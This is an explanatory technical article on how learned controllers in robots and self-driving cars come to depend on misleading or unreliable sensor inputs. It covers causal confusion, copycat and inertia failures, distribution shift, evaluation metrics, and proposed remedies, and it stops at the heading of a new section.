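# When Learned Controllers in Robots and Self-Driving Vehicles Depend on the Wrong or Unreliable Sensor Inputs

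## How a learned controller turns sensor readings into movement

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movement. Developers use learned controllers to drive cars, move robot arms and keep legged robots upright. They supply recordings of the job done well, or a simulator in which the model can practise, instead of writing rules such as "brake at a red light". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recordings or earn a high score in the simulator.

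That procedure does not separate the reason for an action from things that tend to accompany it, so a controller can learn to rely on the wrong input. The right input can also become unreliable when fog hides the road, a sensor drifts or someone tampers with the scene. In either case, a heavy machine may keep moving when it should stop.

### One cycle in a car and one in a robot arm

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model that takes images from two forward-facing cameras, one with a 120-degree field of view and one with a 30-degree field of view, and a record of the car's recent motion. A car's measurements of its own speed, acceleration and steering are called ego status. An encoder converts each image into lists of numbers, 160 for a 448-by-280-pixel image. A vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, processes these lists and writes a short explanation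 of what the car should do and why. A decoder then outputs 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the acceleration and path curvature for one tenth of a second.

Simple equations of motion turn the pairs of acceleration and curvature into a path. At each step, the speed changes by 0.1 times the acceleration, and the heading changes by roughly 0.1 times the curvature times the speed. For example, a car moving at 10 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 50 metres (curvature 0.02) turns by 0.02 radians per step, a little over one degree. A conventional controller then makes the vehicle follow the path. NVIDIA's simulator uses a model predictive controller, which repeatedly computes the commands that best keep the vehicle on the planned path. In road tests, the model's own computation took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. The cycle then repeats with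 new images.

The robot arm's cycle follows the same pattern, but with more time between camera readings. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that receives two or three camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint angles. Joint angles are an example of proprioception, a robot's sensing of its own body. The model starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a "chunk" of 50 future actions. This takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Most of the robots in the study accept 50 commands a second and carry out 25 of the 50 actions before the model runs again, so the arm moves for half a second based on old images. If a person's hand enters the workspace just after the cameras capture their images, it can't affect the model's output until the next cycle. For two slower arms in the study, the time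 between readings is 0.8 seconds.

Here, the model's commands also pass to conventional low-level controllers, such as PID controllers, which set the motor effort from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change (*VoxelSBFL*, 2026). The model can finish a task with a small number of sensor readings. The robots in *rMuscle* (2026) typically needed between 4 and 40 cycles per task.

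### Four kinds of control software

Modular driving software is the older design. It separates perception, planning and control (*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, 2026), and engineers can inspect each module's output. However, errors propagate between modules, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026). If the perception module misses a cyclist, the planner will not account for that cyclist when it chooses a path.

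End-to-end driving models learn the whole process of turning sensor readings into a driving action or path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end if developers optimise it for that final output, even if it also builds maps and object lists along the way. Training the parts together lets perception adapt to what planning needs, but it also makes faults harder to trace. Guan and colleagues warn that such a model may rely on ego status or the route command and underuse its cameras.

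Vision-language-action models are vision-language models extended to output robot actions. Alpamayo-R1 and π0 are both examples, so the category overlaps with end-to-end driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces these models from RT-2, whose largest version produced one to three actions a second, to current models that output several actions at a time. These sequences, called chunks, keep the robot moving smoothly between slow computations.

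Walking controllers are much smaller and faster. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, put them below 10 million parameters, against 3.3 billion in π0, and at 50 to 200 cycles a second. Developers commonly train them entirely in simulation. The controller in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) has no camera at all. Its inputs are joint positions and velocities, the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity and its own last action. Its outputs are target angles for 12 joints, 50 times a second. A faster loop turns the targets into torques, by a rule that in simplified form reads

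torque = K_p × (target angle − measured angle) − K_d × joint speed

where K_p and K_d are fixed gains. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) uses a version of this rule for a humanoid. The measured angle enters twice, once in the controller's input and once in the torque rule, so a faulty joint sensor distorts both.

### State, observation and policy

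The state, s, is the true situation of the machine and its surroundings: the position and speed of every car and person, the grip of the road, the load on each joint. The observation, o, is everything the controller receives at one moment, including camera images, radar or lidar returns, speed, joint angles and instructions. The policy, π, maps the observation to an action:

a = π(o)

Many policies draw the action at random from a distribution that depends on o, written π(a | o). In both versions, the action depends on the observation and not directly on the state. If two states produce the same observation, the controller has no basis for acting differently in them. Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van in one state and nobody is there in the other. If the camera images are identical, the car has to approach slowly enough to be safe with the child there in order to be safe in both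 cases.

This is partial observability, and it affects every machine discussed so far. The walking controller above does not receive its own forward velocity, though a second network that scores its progress during training does. Walking robots without cameras can react to an obstacle only after touching it (*HuMam*, 2025). Memory helps when the two states looked different earlier, for instance because the child was visible before walking behind the van. But most vision-language-action models use only the present observation. Kadam and Parsa give two reasons: a long record of past observations takes a lot of computation to process, and it contains more coincidental patterns that the controller could rely on instead of the real reason for an action.

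### How training ties inputs to actions

Behaviour cloning trains a controller by supervised learning to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. The recordings consist of pairs, an observation o_i and the expert's action a_i, and training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average error

(1/n) Σ L(a_i, π_θ(o_i))

where L measures how far the controller's action lies from the expert's. Data is plentiful: about 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations for π0, and 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities for Alpamayo-R1. Nothing in the formula refers to the expert's reasons or to the consequences of an error. With an ordinary distance measure, a path 20 centimetres too far towards an empty verge costs as much as one 20 centimetres too far towards a cyclist. Sometimes the observation is also too thin to determine the action. At a junction the same image is compatible with turning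 left and with turning right, which is why, as Guan and colleagues recount, developers began to feed the route command in as an extra input.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller with a score instead of recorded answers. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. For the humanoid mentioned above, the score rises when the robot follows the commanded velocity and moves plausibly, and falls with wasted energy, oscillation and hard impacts. The camera-less walker trained in 4,096 simulated copies at once and gathered nearly two billion samples. NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning after imitation, with penalties for predicted collisions and jerky motion. Unlike plain imitation, reinforcement learning can penalize harm directly, but only harm that the designers thought of and the simulation can represent.

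The expert in the recordings may also have had better information than the controller will. Simulated experts often work from the true state of the simulated world. Guan and colleagues point out that such an expert can drive perfectly and still be a bad teacher, because it bases its decisions on things the controller's cameras do not show. If the expert brakes for a hidden pedestrian, the controller can only associate the braking with whatever was visible at the time.

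### Distribution shift, and two ways of testing

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a controller meets in training and those it meets in use. Some of it comes from changes in the world, such as another city, another season or a wet floor. For walking robots, much of it comes from differences between the simulator and the hardware. *ECO* (2026) lists noisy joint-velocity readings and orientation estimates that drift after a reset, and addresses them by adding noise and bias of similar size during training. This is a form of domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions so that the controller can handle many of them. Frey and colleagues note the drawback that this produces an average solution that fits no particular robot exactly.

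A controller can also cause the shift itself. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few examples of recovering from its edge. When a controller trained to imitate these recordings makes a small error, it gets sensor readings slightly unlike those it was trained on, makes a larger error and drifts further. To counter this, developers add artificial disturbances or recorded corrections to the training. The problem has also influenced how researchers test their models.

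Open-loop evaluation compares the controller's predicted actions with a recording. The next observation comes from the recording whatever the controller does, so errors cannot build up. In closed-loop evaluation, the controller's actions determine what it observes next. *DriveE2E* (2025) also distinguishes between other road users who react to the car and those who replay their recorded movements. Many tests fall in between.

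*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven driving systems and compared their average distance from the recorded path with their closed-loop driving scores. The rank correlation was −0.36, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a small distance reliably indicated good driving, the correlation would have been near −1. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop measure, which checks the predicted path for collisions, road departures and progress, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Eight systems is a small sample, and the figures come from several papers, but the problem seems to lie more in measuring distance to one human's path than in open-loop testing itself.

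NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in closed-loop simulation on 75 difficult scenes in which other road users replayed their recorded movements. The rendered images degrade away from the original path, so the company excluded events in which the car had strayed more than four metres from it. This is a sensible precaution against rendering artefacts, but it also removes some of the cases least like the controller's training data.

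### Observation dependence

The observation dependence of a controller is how much its action changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. Split the observation into n inputs, replace the i-th input o_i with an alternative o_i′, and compare:

dependence on input i = ‖ π(o_1, …, o_i, …, o_n) − π(o_1, …, o_i′, …, o_n) ‖

When a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is stepping out, its planned action must depend heavily on its view of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is edited out of the camera image while the speed and route command stay the same, the plan should switch from hard braking to cruising, and a dependence near zero would be alarming. But if the pedestrian stays in the image and only the advertisement on the wall behind is changed, any sizeable change in braking is a fault. So no amount of dependence is good or bad in itself. The amount also varies from moment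 to moment and with what replaces the original content.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, state the ideal in terms of two parts of an observation. The causal part, u, is what the right action depends on; for a robot picking up an object, this is the object's shape and pose. The other part, v, might be the texture of the background. A controller that ignores the background satisfies

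P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

The condition means that once u is known, also knowing v does not change the probability of any action. The controller can still depend on u as much as the task requires. Applying the condition requires first deciding which inputs belong in u, which is hard for driving. For example, a ball rolling into the road is barely an obstacle itself, but it matters because a child may follow it.

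### From dependence to harm

A shortcut is an input feature that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. For example, if the same tablecloth appears in every recording of a picking task, the tablecloth predicts the grasp. Tong and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, argue that networks adopt shortcuts that are easier to extract than the causal features, even when the causal features predict better. The standard driving example is a controller that brakes because the dashboard's brake light is on. A shortcut can go undetected as long as the tests resemble the training data.

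Harm can also occur when the controller relies on the right input but that input fails. Dirt, glare or fog can hide the information the controller needs, as in the low-visibility Tesla crashes that US regulators have investigated. The controller can also misinterpret usable sensor data and treat a real obstacle as harmless.

Even when every sensor works, the readings can differ from those in training, as when a walking robot steps onto a surface that its simulator never included. The function π still returns an action, because it returns one for any observation, and that action may not show that the situation is new.

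Finally, someone may alter the input on purpose. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a robot that follows a person from about one metre away, using a network that turns laser scans into motor commands. The networks that followed best in ordinary use could crash the robot when given maliciously altered input. Networks trained to be provably immune to such input followed much worse.

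These causes of failure can combine in one accident, since a shortcut often does no harm until the surroundings change. Distinguishing them is still useful because their remedies differ. More varied training data can make a controller rely less on a shortcut, but it will not recover what a camera misses when it faces the sun.

### Failing a task and endangering someone

Task success, the usual measure of a robot's performance, doesn't measure safety. By that measure, a robot arm that stops harmlessly halfway through folding a shirt fails, while one that folds the shirt perfectly but hits a bystander succeeds. Black and colleagues scored π0 by progress, giving a point for each object in the correct bin or each egg in the carton. Their scoring rules don't cover contact with a person or excessive force. Tong and colleagues likewise measured their robots only by task success rate. Such experiments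 can show convincingly that a controller relies on the wrong input, but whether anyone would have been hurt depends on what the arm did during the failed attempts, how fast it moved and who was nearby.

Driving tests often combine collisions with other measures in a single score. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in the simulator CARLA, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light. One of its two scoring protocols also applies a penalty of 0.70 for driving too slowly. A car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that completes half the route without any infraction. Among the eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared, the driving score correlated more strongly with progress along the route (0.83) than with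 avoidance of at-fault collisions (0.45), partly because all eight avoided nearly all such collisions in the open-loop test.

Counting different kinds of failure separately gives a better measure of danger. NVIDIA reported that Alpamayo-R1 left the drivable area 35% less often and came too close to another road user 25% less often than a version of the model that outputs only a path. These counts are still only proxies for injury. Stopping also does not always prevent harm. A stationary robot arm is usually safe, but a car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, and a humanoid robot that stops balancing falls over.

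## Imitating the trace of an action instead of its cause

A recording of an expert driver also captures the effects of the driver's own actions. When the driver brakes, a light on the dashboard comes on, the speed reading falls, and the scene shifts less from one camera frame to the next. A controller trained on the recording receives these effects as input. Drivers who have started to brake usually keep braking for a second or more, so each of these traces predicts the next action very well.

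This shortcut causes few errors on the recorded data, because a competent person starts the braking every time, but on the road the controller has to start it. Until it does, the brake light stays off, the speed stays steady and the past frames show a car that isn't slowing down, so every trace indicates that the car should keep going.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration, which compares two hypothetical controllers with the same network design. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and model B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both have low error on the recordings of expert driving. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians, while model A brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is already on. Model A shows causal confusion, which means treating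 an effect of the expert's action, or something that accompanies it, as its cause. One symptom is that the controller drives worse when it receives more information.

The argument behind the example uses a small causal graph. Let X_t be the observation at time t and A_t the expert's action. Then

(X_{t−1}, A_{t−1}) → every component of X_t

some components of X_t → A_t

In the causal graph, the pedestrian's position has an arrow to A_t and the brake light has none. The light and the braking are still correlated in the recordings because both follow from the previous moment, when the pedestrian was already in the road and the driver was already braking. That correlation depends on who chose the previous action, so it changes once the controller replaces the expert, while the pedestrian remains as good a reason to brake as before. Switching the light on by hand and observing whether the driver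 brakes would reveal the difference. Causal inference writes such an intervention as do(X). To keep working after it replaces the expert, a controller has to learn P(A | do(X)), which can differ from the P(A | X) found in recordings.

To demonstrate the effect, de Haan and colleagues added a trace, the expert's previous action, to the observations in five simulated tasks. In the three that were Atari video games, the trace was a small number in a corner of the screen. Controllers that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that couldn't, or never caught up. In Pong, the controller that saw the number had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played the game.

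The same pattern had appeared in driving without anyone deliberately introducing it. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained controllers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a history of the car's positions. Adding the history improved the prediction measure from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5 and interventions from 1.3 to 2.9. Results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

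### Searching for the right inputs

The proposed cure is a search over masks. A mask G is a list of ones and zeros, one for each feature of the observation, and a zero hides that feature. With n features there are 2^n masks, more than a billion for the 30 features used in Pong. Training a separate controller for each would be hopeless, so de Haan and colleagues train one network on randomly masked observations and give it the mask as an extra input:

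π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies each feature by its one or zero. The network can then act under any mask.

Recordings alone can't show which mask is right, because a controller that relies on the brake light fits them so well. One way to choose is to run the controller under different masks, record the total reward of each run, and fit a linear model of how much each feature raises or lowers the reward. The search then samples masks with higher predicted reward more often. The other way is to collect the situations in which differently masked controllers disagree most, ask the expert what to do in them, and keep the mask whose controller best matches the expert's answers.

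Trial runs restored most of the lost performance within tens of episodes in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In both, the search kept the true causes and dropped the planted action. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and dropped the number. Expert queries failed in the Atari games but worked in MountainCar and Hopper, where they took far fewer labels than DAgger, the standard method in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. For a similar reward, DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

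The search depends on each feature representing one quantity. When the experimenters scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that every number mixed several quantities, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert queries. Camera pixels mix quantities far more, so for the Atari games a separate network first had to compress each image into a few dozen features. Trial runs are also poorly suited to real cars, because some would put a controller on the road that brakes only when the brake light is on.

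### Copying the last action

Suppose a driver brakes on 20 separate occasions in a 1,000-frame recording that begins and ends with the brake released. The action changes in 40 frames, 20 where braking starts and 20 where it stops. A controller that repeats the last recorded action gets those 40 frames wrong and the other 960 right, an accuracy of 96%. But its errors include all 20 frames in which the driver had to decide to brake. In closed loop, the controller repeats its own last action instead of the driver's, so if it starts with the brake released, it never brakes.

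If each braking episode lasts ten frames, a controller with no brake is right in 80% of the frames. The copier scores 16 percentage points higher in open-loop evaluation, but on the road neither controller ever brakes. A third controller that uses the view of the road and is right in 95% of the frames, including 19 of the 20 onsets, would prevent nearly all the crashes. Behaviour cloning would still favour the copier, because its error is 4% rather than 5%.

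Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, state the general condition. Cloning favours copying when

share of frames where the expert's action changes < error of the best-driving controller on the recordings

They present this as an intuition rather than a theorem, but it indicates when to worry. Experts who act smoothly make the left side small, and cluttered scenes or noisy demonstrations make the right side large. A faster camera also lowers the left side. At twice the frame rate, the same drive has 2,000 frames but still only 40 changes, so copying is right 98% of the time.

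The name for this behaviour comes from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020). The controllers in that study received two successive readings of a simulated robot's joint positions. They were not given the previous action, but a network can infer it from those readings. To detect copying, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict each action from only the nine actions before it. If a cloned controller merely continues what it was doing, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's.

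In all six robots tested, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's. The prediction error was about 3 times smaller for the clone in a running cheetah-like robot, 8 times smaller in Hopper and 38 times smaller in a humanoid. The more predictable a clone's actions were relative to the expert's, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn. A two-legged walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some of the cheetahs never started to move. Six robots are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the test is useful because it needs only a log of actions.

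A controller can also benefit from memory even when it copies. The cheetah averaged −38 with a single reading and 820 with two, while the expert scored 1,336. An engineer who saw only the improvement would have had no reason to suspect copying.

### The inertia problem

A car's current speed carries a trace of past actions, even when the controller has no memory. Speed is a standard part of ego status, and a controller working from a single image needs it to tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed. But while a car waits at a red light, its speed is zero in every frame, and the driver nearly always keeps it there. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found what they called the inertia problem, in which their controllers learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so the cars stopped too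 often and then had trouble setting off again.

The researchers trained controllers in the CARLA simulator on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a rule-based expert that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. They counted the episodes that failed because the car sat still, with the accelerator unused, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data. Ten hours gave the best overall results in most conditions, particularly in dense traffic and in an unfamiliar town.

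The extra hours of driving came from the same small town and mostly contained more cruising, waiting, and following. Rare events did not become varied enough to outweigh the correlation between being stopped and staying stopped. The result shows that adding data can strengthen a shortcut when the new data repeats the same correlation, although more data usually helps a network.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages it to extract visual cues related to speed, such as free road or the colour of a traffic light, and so depend less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

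The same mechanism can produce a car that gets stuck or a car that never brakes, and chance can influence which one a developer gets. Two of the controllers differed only in the random seed used in training. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop unnecessarily and run out of time.

### Removing the trace or reducing its influence

The simplest remedy is to give the controller only the current frame, as in most vision-language-action models. How much this hurts performance depends on what else the controller can sense. Wen and colleagues showed this in a 2021 study by testing several methods in CARLA's dense traffic, with and without the car's speed as an input. Controllers with a history received the six previous frames as well as the current one.

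| Controller | Episodes completed, with speed input | Episodes completed, without speed input |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Frame history | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| History, with past frames randomly hidden in training | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| History, with past-action information removed | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| History, with DAgger and 120,000 expert labels | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| History, with keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 36.8% |

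Adding past frames made the controller worse when it also received the speed reading. A single frame was nearly useless without that reading, because a still image does not show how fast anything is moving. Randomly hiding past frames during training, a compromise that Waymo's ChauffeurNet project introduced, made almost no difference here.

A more selective approach is to remove only the information about the past action. The 2020 system of Wen and colleagues has an encoder, which turns the observation history into a list of numbers e_t, and a decoder, which turns e_t into an action. A third network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action a_{t−1} from e_t, and training rewards the encoder for making it fail. Done crudely, this backfires. The right action usually equals the previous one, so deleting everything about the previous action also deletes most of what the controller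 needs. The solution is to tell the adversary the correct current action a_t. The encoder then maximises

H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t)

which is the uncertainty that remains about the previous action when both e_t and the current action are known. In the braking example, if the car was braking and should continue, the adversary already knows that from a_t, and the encoder gains nothing by hiding it. At the onset, a_t is "brake" and the previous action was "release", and the encoder has to hide the second fact.

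A further penalty limits the total information that passes from encoder to decoder. With both the adversary and this penalty, the average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper (the expert scored 1,780) and from 592 to 1,296 in the two-legged walker (expert 2,428). The humanoid barely improved, from 565 to 671 (expert 4,963). With the adversary alone, Hopper's reward more than doubled, but its error on held-out recordings became about ten times larger, so choosing between the two controllers by open-loop error would have favored the worse one. The method has not worked well on camera images, as its inventors acknowledged and the table shows.

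Keyframe weighting leaves the inputs alone and changes how much each frame counts. Wen and colleagues first train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions only. Wherever this deliberate copycat makes a large error, the expert must have reacted to something outside the action history, such as a light turning green. Those frames get a higher weight w_t in the training objective:

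Σ w_t (π(o_{t−H}, …, o_t) − a_t)²

If each of the 40 change frames in the 1,000-frame example counts five times, the copier's error rises from 4% to 200/1,160, or about 17%. The error of the controller that looks at the road stays at 5% if its mistakes are evenly spread, so training now favors this safer controller.

In the CARLA test, this controller slowed behind a slow-moving car that the ordinary history-based controller hit. It had 43 collisions in 100 test episodes, compared with 60 for DAgger, though it also drove more slowly, at 14.9 km/h compared with 18.5. When the speed reading was available, it only matched the single-frame controller. If the weights are too large, the network learns too little from ordinary driving, and some cars then failed to stay in their lane. Mislabelled frames could also get high weights, since a copycat can't predict a labelling error.

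*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also uses masking, but without expert queries, rewards or a known causal graph. The method relies on an experimenter usually being able to choose the state in which a system starts. The expert's earlier actions did not produce that state, so correlations that come only from past actions are absent from it. Under certain assumptions, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that their algorithm never masks an input that influences the expert. It may keep some inputs that should be masked, but varying the starting state reduces their number. This is the safer error, since a controller that can still see the brake light can also still see the pedestrian. They demonstrate the method only on two simple systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm, with features that are already separate.

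GABRIL, a 2025 method for gaze-based regularization, records where human demonstrators look and penalises the network in training when its internal activity concentrates elsewhere in the image. This suits the brake light example, because drivers have little reason to watch the light. It should help less when the trace lies in how relevant objects move between frames, because a driver watching the car ahead is looking at the same pixels that reveal the driver's own braking.

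### Causal confusion or feedback?

Researchers disagree about whether these failures are a problem of causation. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the failures are a form of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right action for each input stays the same. They attribute the shift to feedback, as in a car's drift towards the edge of its lane. If the controller brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it was braking, which makes it more likely to brake again.

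Their objection to the causal account is that a confounder, a common cause of an input and an action, distorts the relation between them only if it is hidden. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the previous state and action were observable. P(A | do(X)) therefore equals P(A | X), and plain behaviour cloning would learn the right rule given unlimited data covering every situation. On this view, the brake-light controller fails because its data is finite or its network can't represent the expert exactly. Some error is then unavoidable, and it concentrates in the features with the strongest feedback.

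If a controller errs with probability ε at each of T steps and can't recover from an error, then by a known bound the expected number of wrong steps can grow like T²ε, because each error can spoil up to T later steps. With recovery, it grows like Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 wrong steps without recovery and 0.1 with it.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. If the network can represent the expert exactly, more data is enough. If the expert never visits some situations that the controller will get into, only further access to the expert guarantees recovery. In between lies what they call the Goldilocks regime, where the expert occasionally visits every situation, and a simulator can show how often the learner does. Training can then weight each recorded state s by

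(how often the learner visits s) / (how often the expert visits s)

and, if these weights are accurate, keep the error growing like Tε without new demonstrations. In the 1,000-frame example, a pedestrian ahead with the brake still released is rare for the expert and common for a car that fails to brake, so the onset frames would receive high weights. Keyframe weighting reaches much the same frames by a cheaper route, which is some support for this diagnosis.

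Their experiments also support this. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning matched or nearly matched the expert on most of seven standard control tasks; in Hopper it scored 3,258 and the expert scored 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others had reported poor cloning, including those on causal confusion, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. This weakens the earlier evidence from toy tasks, but it also left them without a benchmark hard enough to show that their own weighting method improves on cloning.

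The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests, because Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause would defeat imitation even with unlimited data. Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse that case with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model trained on recordings that omit this knowledge learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model plays, it has to pick a box at random. If it then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, the calculation gives

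P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1

although nothing has happened to raise the chance above one half. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which carries no evidence about where the prize is:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

More recordings won't remove this error, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, because every recording shows a prize. They also simulated slot machines with an expert who knew which machine was best. In one run, a model that treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best.

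The same problem arises in driving when the expert brakes for pedestrians whom the controller's cameras can't see. In the recordings, a car that passes a parked van without slowing is evidence that nobody is behind the van. A controller with memory may then treat its own failure to slow down as evidence that the road is clear. An expert has to provide counterexamples by giving the right action while the learner is acting, much as in DAgger. Ortega and colleagues conclude that recordings alone can't supply them in general, though the problem shrinks as the sensors capture more of what the expert knew.

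The explanation and the fix depend on whether the observation contains the reason for the action. If it does, as with a visible pedestrian and a brake light, the feedback account is more accurate, and better coverage or weighting of the rare frames can fix the fault. Otherwise, the developer has to add a sensor, remove the expert's advantage or let the expert correct the learner. The inertia problem could involve both kinds of fault, because the traffic light was visible but the expert in those experiments also knew the exact positions of all road users.

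### Robots that use too little of their past

Most of this evidence comes from regression controllers, which output a single best guess for the action. Many newer robot arms use diffusion policies, which, like π0, refine random numbers into a sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied the copycat test to both kinds in three simulated manipulation tasks, using the ratio

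(error in predicting the expert's actions from past ones) / (error in predicting the controller's actions from past ones)

A ratio above 1 indicates copying. The regression controllers were above 1, as expected. The diffusion policies were far below 1, with successive actions 10 to 100 times less tightly linked than the expert's. They appeared to make little use of the long history they received, but random variation in the sampled actions would also lower the ratio, even in a controller that uses its history.

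The proposed remedy, past-token prediction, requires the controller to output the actions of the last 16 steps along with the future ones, rather than hiding past actions from it. The controller must therefore retain information about those actions from its history. To check its predictions during operation, the robot generates several candidate sequences, compares the past part of each with the actions it took, and carries out the candidate that matches best. Using five candidates instead of one raised success by about 5% in three hard simulated tasks.

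On four real tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops or replacing an old mug with a new one, controllers trained this way succeeded 70% of the time on average. Controllers without history succeeded 15% of the time, and those with history but without the extra training almost always failed on three of the four tasks. Controllers without history replaced the wrong object or miscounted scoops, whereas those with history but without the extra training fumbled the grasp.

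Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, argue that such training aids don't address the underlying problem of coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and near-perfect demonstrations contain only a small fraction of them. For example, a robot that misses its first grasp already has a history unlike any in the training set.

They tested this with a robot that had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every episode. During training, they made the network report how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needs to remember. Its accuracy on new expert recordings went up. On the robot's own attempts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from about 56% to 19%. This training should have fixed the problem if the cause had been a lack of incentive to learn the right feature.

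The Big Picture Policies method gives the controller the current images plus a few key frames from the past. About once a second, a separate vision-language model processes the camera image and answers a simple question, such as whether a drawer has just been opened. The controller's memory keeps only the frames in which such an event begins. Two attempts that differ in fumbles and detours therefore produce nearly the same input, so the demonstrations cover far more of the situations the robot will encounter.

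Across four real two-armed tasks, the average success rate was 54%, against 32% for past-token prediction, 13% for plain history and 14% for the current images alone. Past-token prediction helped when the robot's past movements showed how far the task had progressed, but not when they were ambiguous. For example, an arm pulls back from a drawer in the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key. Plain history led to copycat behaviour in a modern controller: a robot that was supposed to scoop marshmallows sometimes performed the dropping motion with an empty gripper.

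Using key frames makes the robot depend on the vision-language model that identifies them. When the model mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful scoop, the robot pressed the "finished" button too early. The model also takes three to five seconds to answer. This is tolerable for counting scoops, because the robot still receives current images without that delay. But a car at 50 km/h covers more than 40 metres in three seconds, so a memory that late would be of little use for a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a lorry.

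*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) challenges the case against plain history. The team trained nearly 200 controllers with histories of up to 80 steps in simulation and 92 on a real robot, and found that the result depends heavily on the amount of data and on the network. The transformer design used in the work on past-token prediction often failed with long histories. A design that uses cross-attention to look up relevant parts of the history did much better. With it, plain history reached a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task from only 100 demonstrations, although the robot and the setting differed from those in Sobol Mark and colleagues' experiments.

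One of their tasks distinguishes failures of memory from failures of skill. A robot has to push a block to the centre of a table, move away, and then push the block back to where it came from. With little data, long-history controllers often failed to finish the pushing, but when they did finish, they mostly returned the block to the correct side. The long history had made the pushing harder to learn, and forgetting was rarely the problem. Training the same controller on a mixture of short and long histories improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 when data was scarce, depending on the task.

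Researchers also disagree about why past-token prediction worked. Torne and colleagues trained the image-processing part of their network on short histories and then froze it, only to save memory and time. Agarwal and colleagues reproduced the method and found that freezing contributed to its success, but Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing made history-based controllers substantially worse. The groups used different networks and tasks, and nobody has yet run the comparison that would settle the disagreement.

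## Robots that follow familiar scenery instead of the instruction

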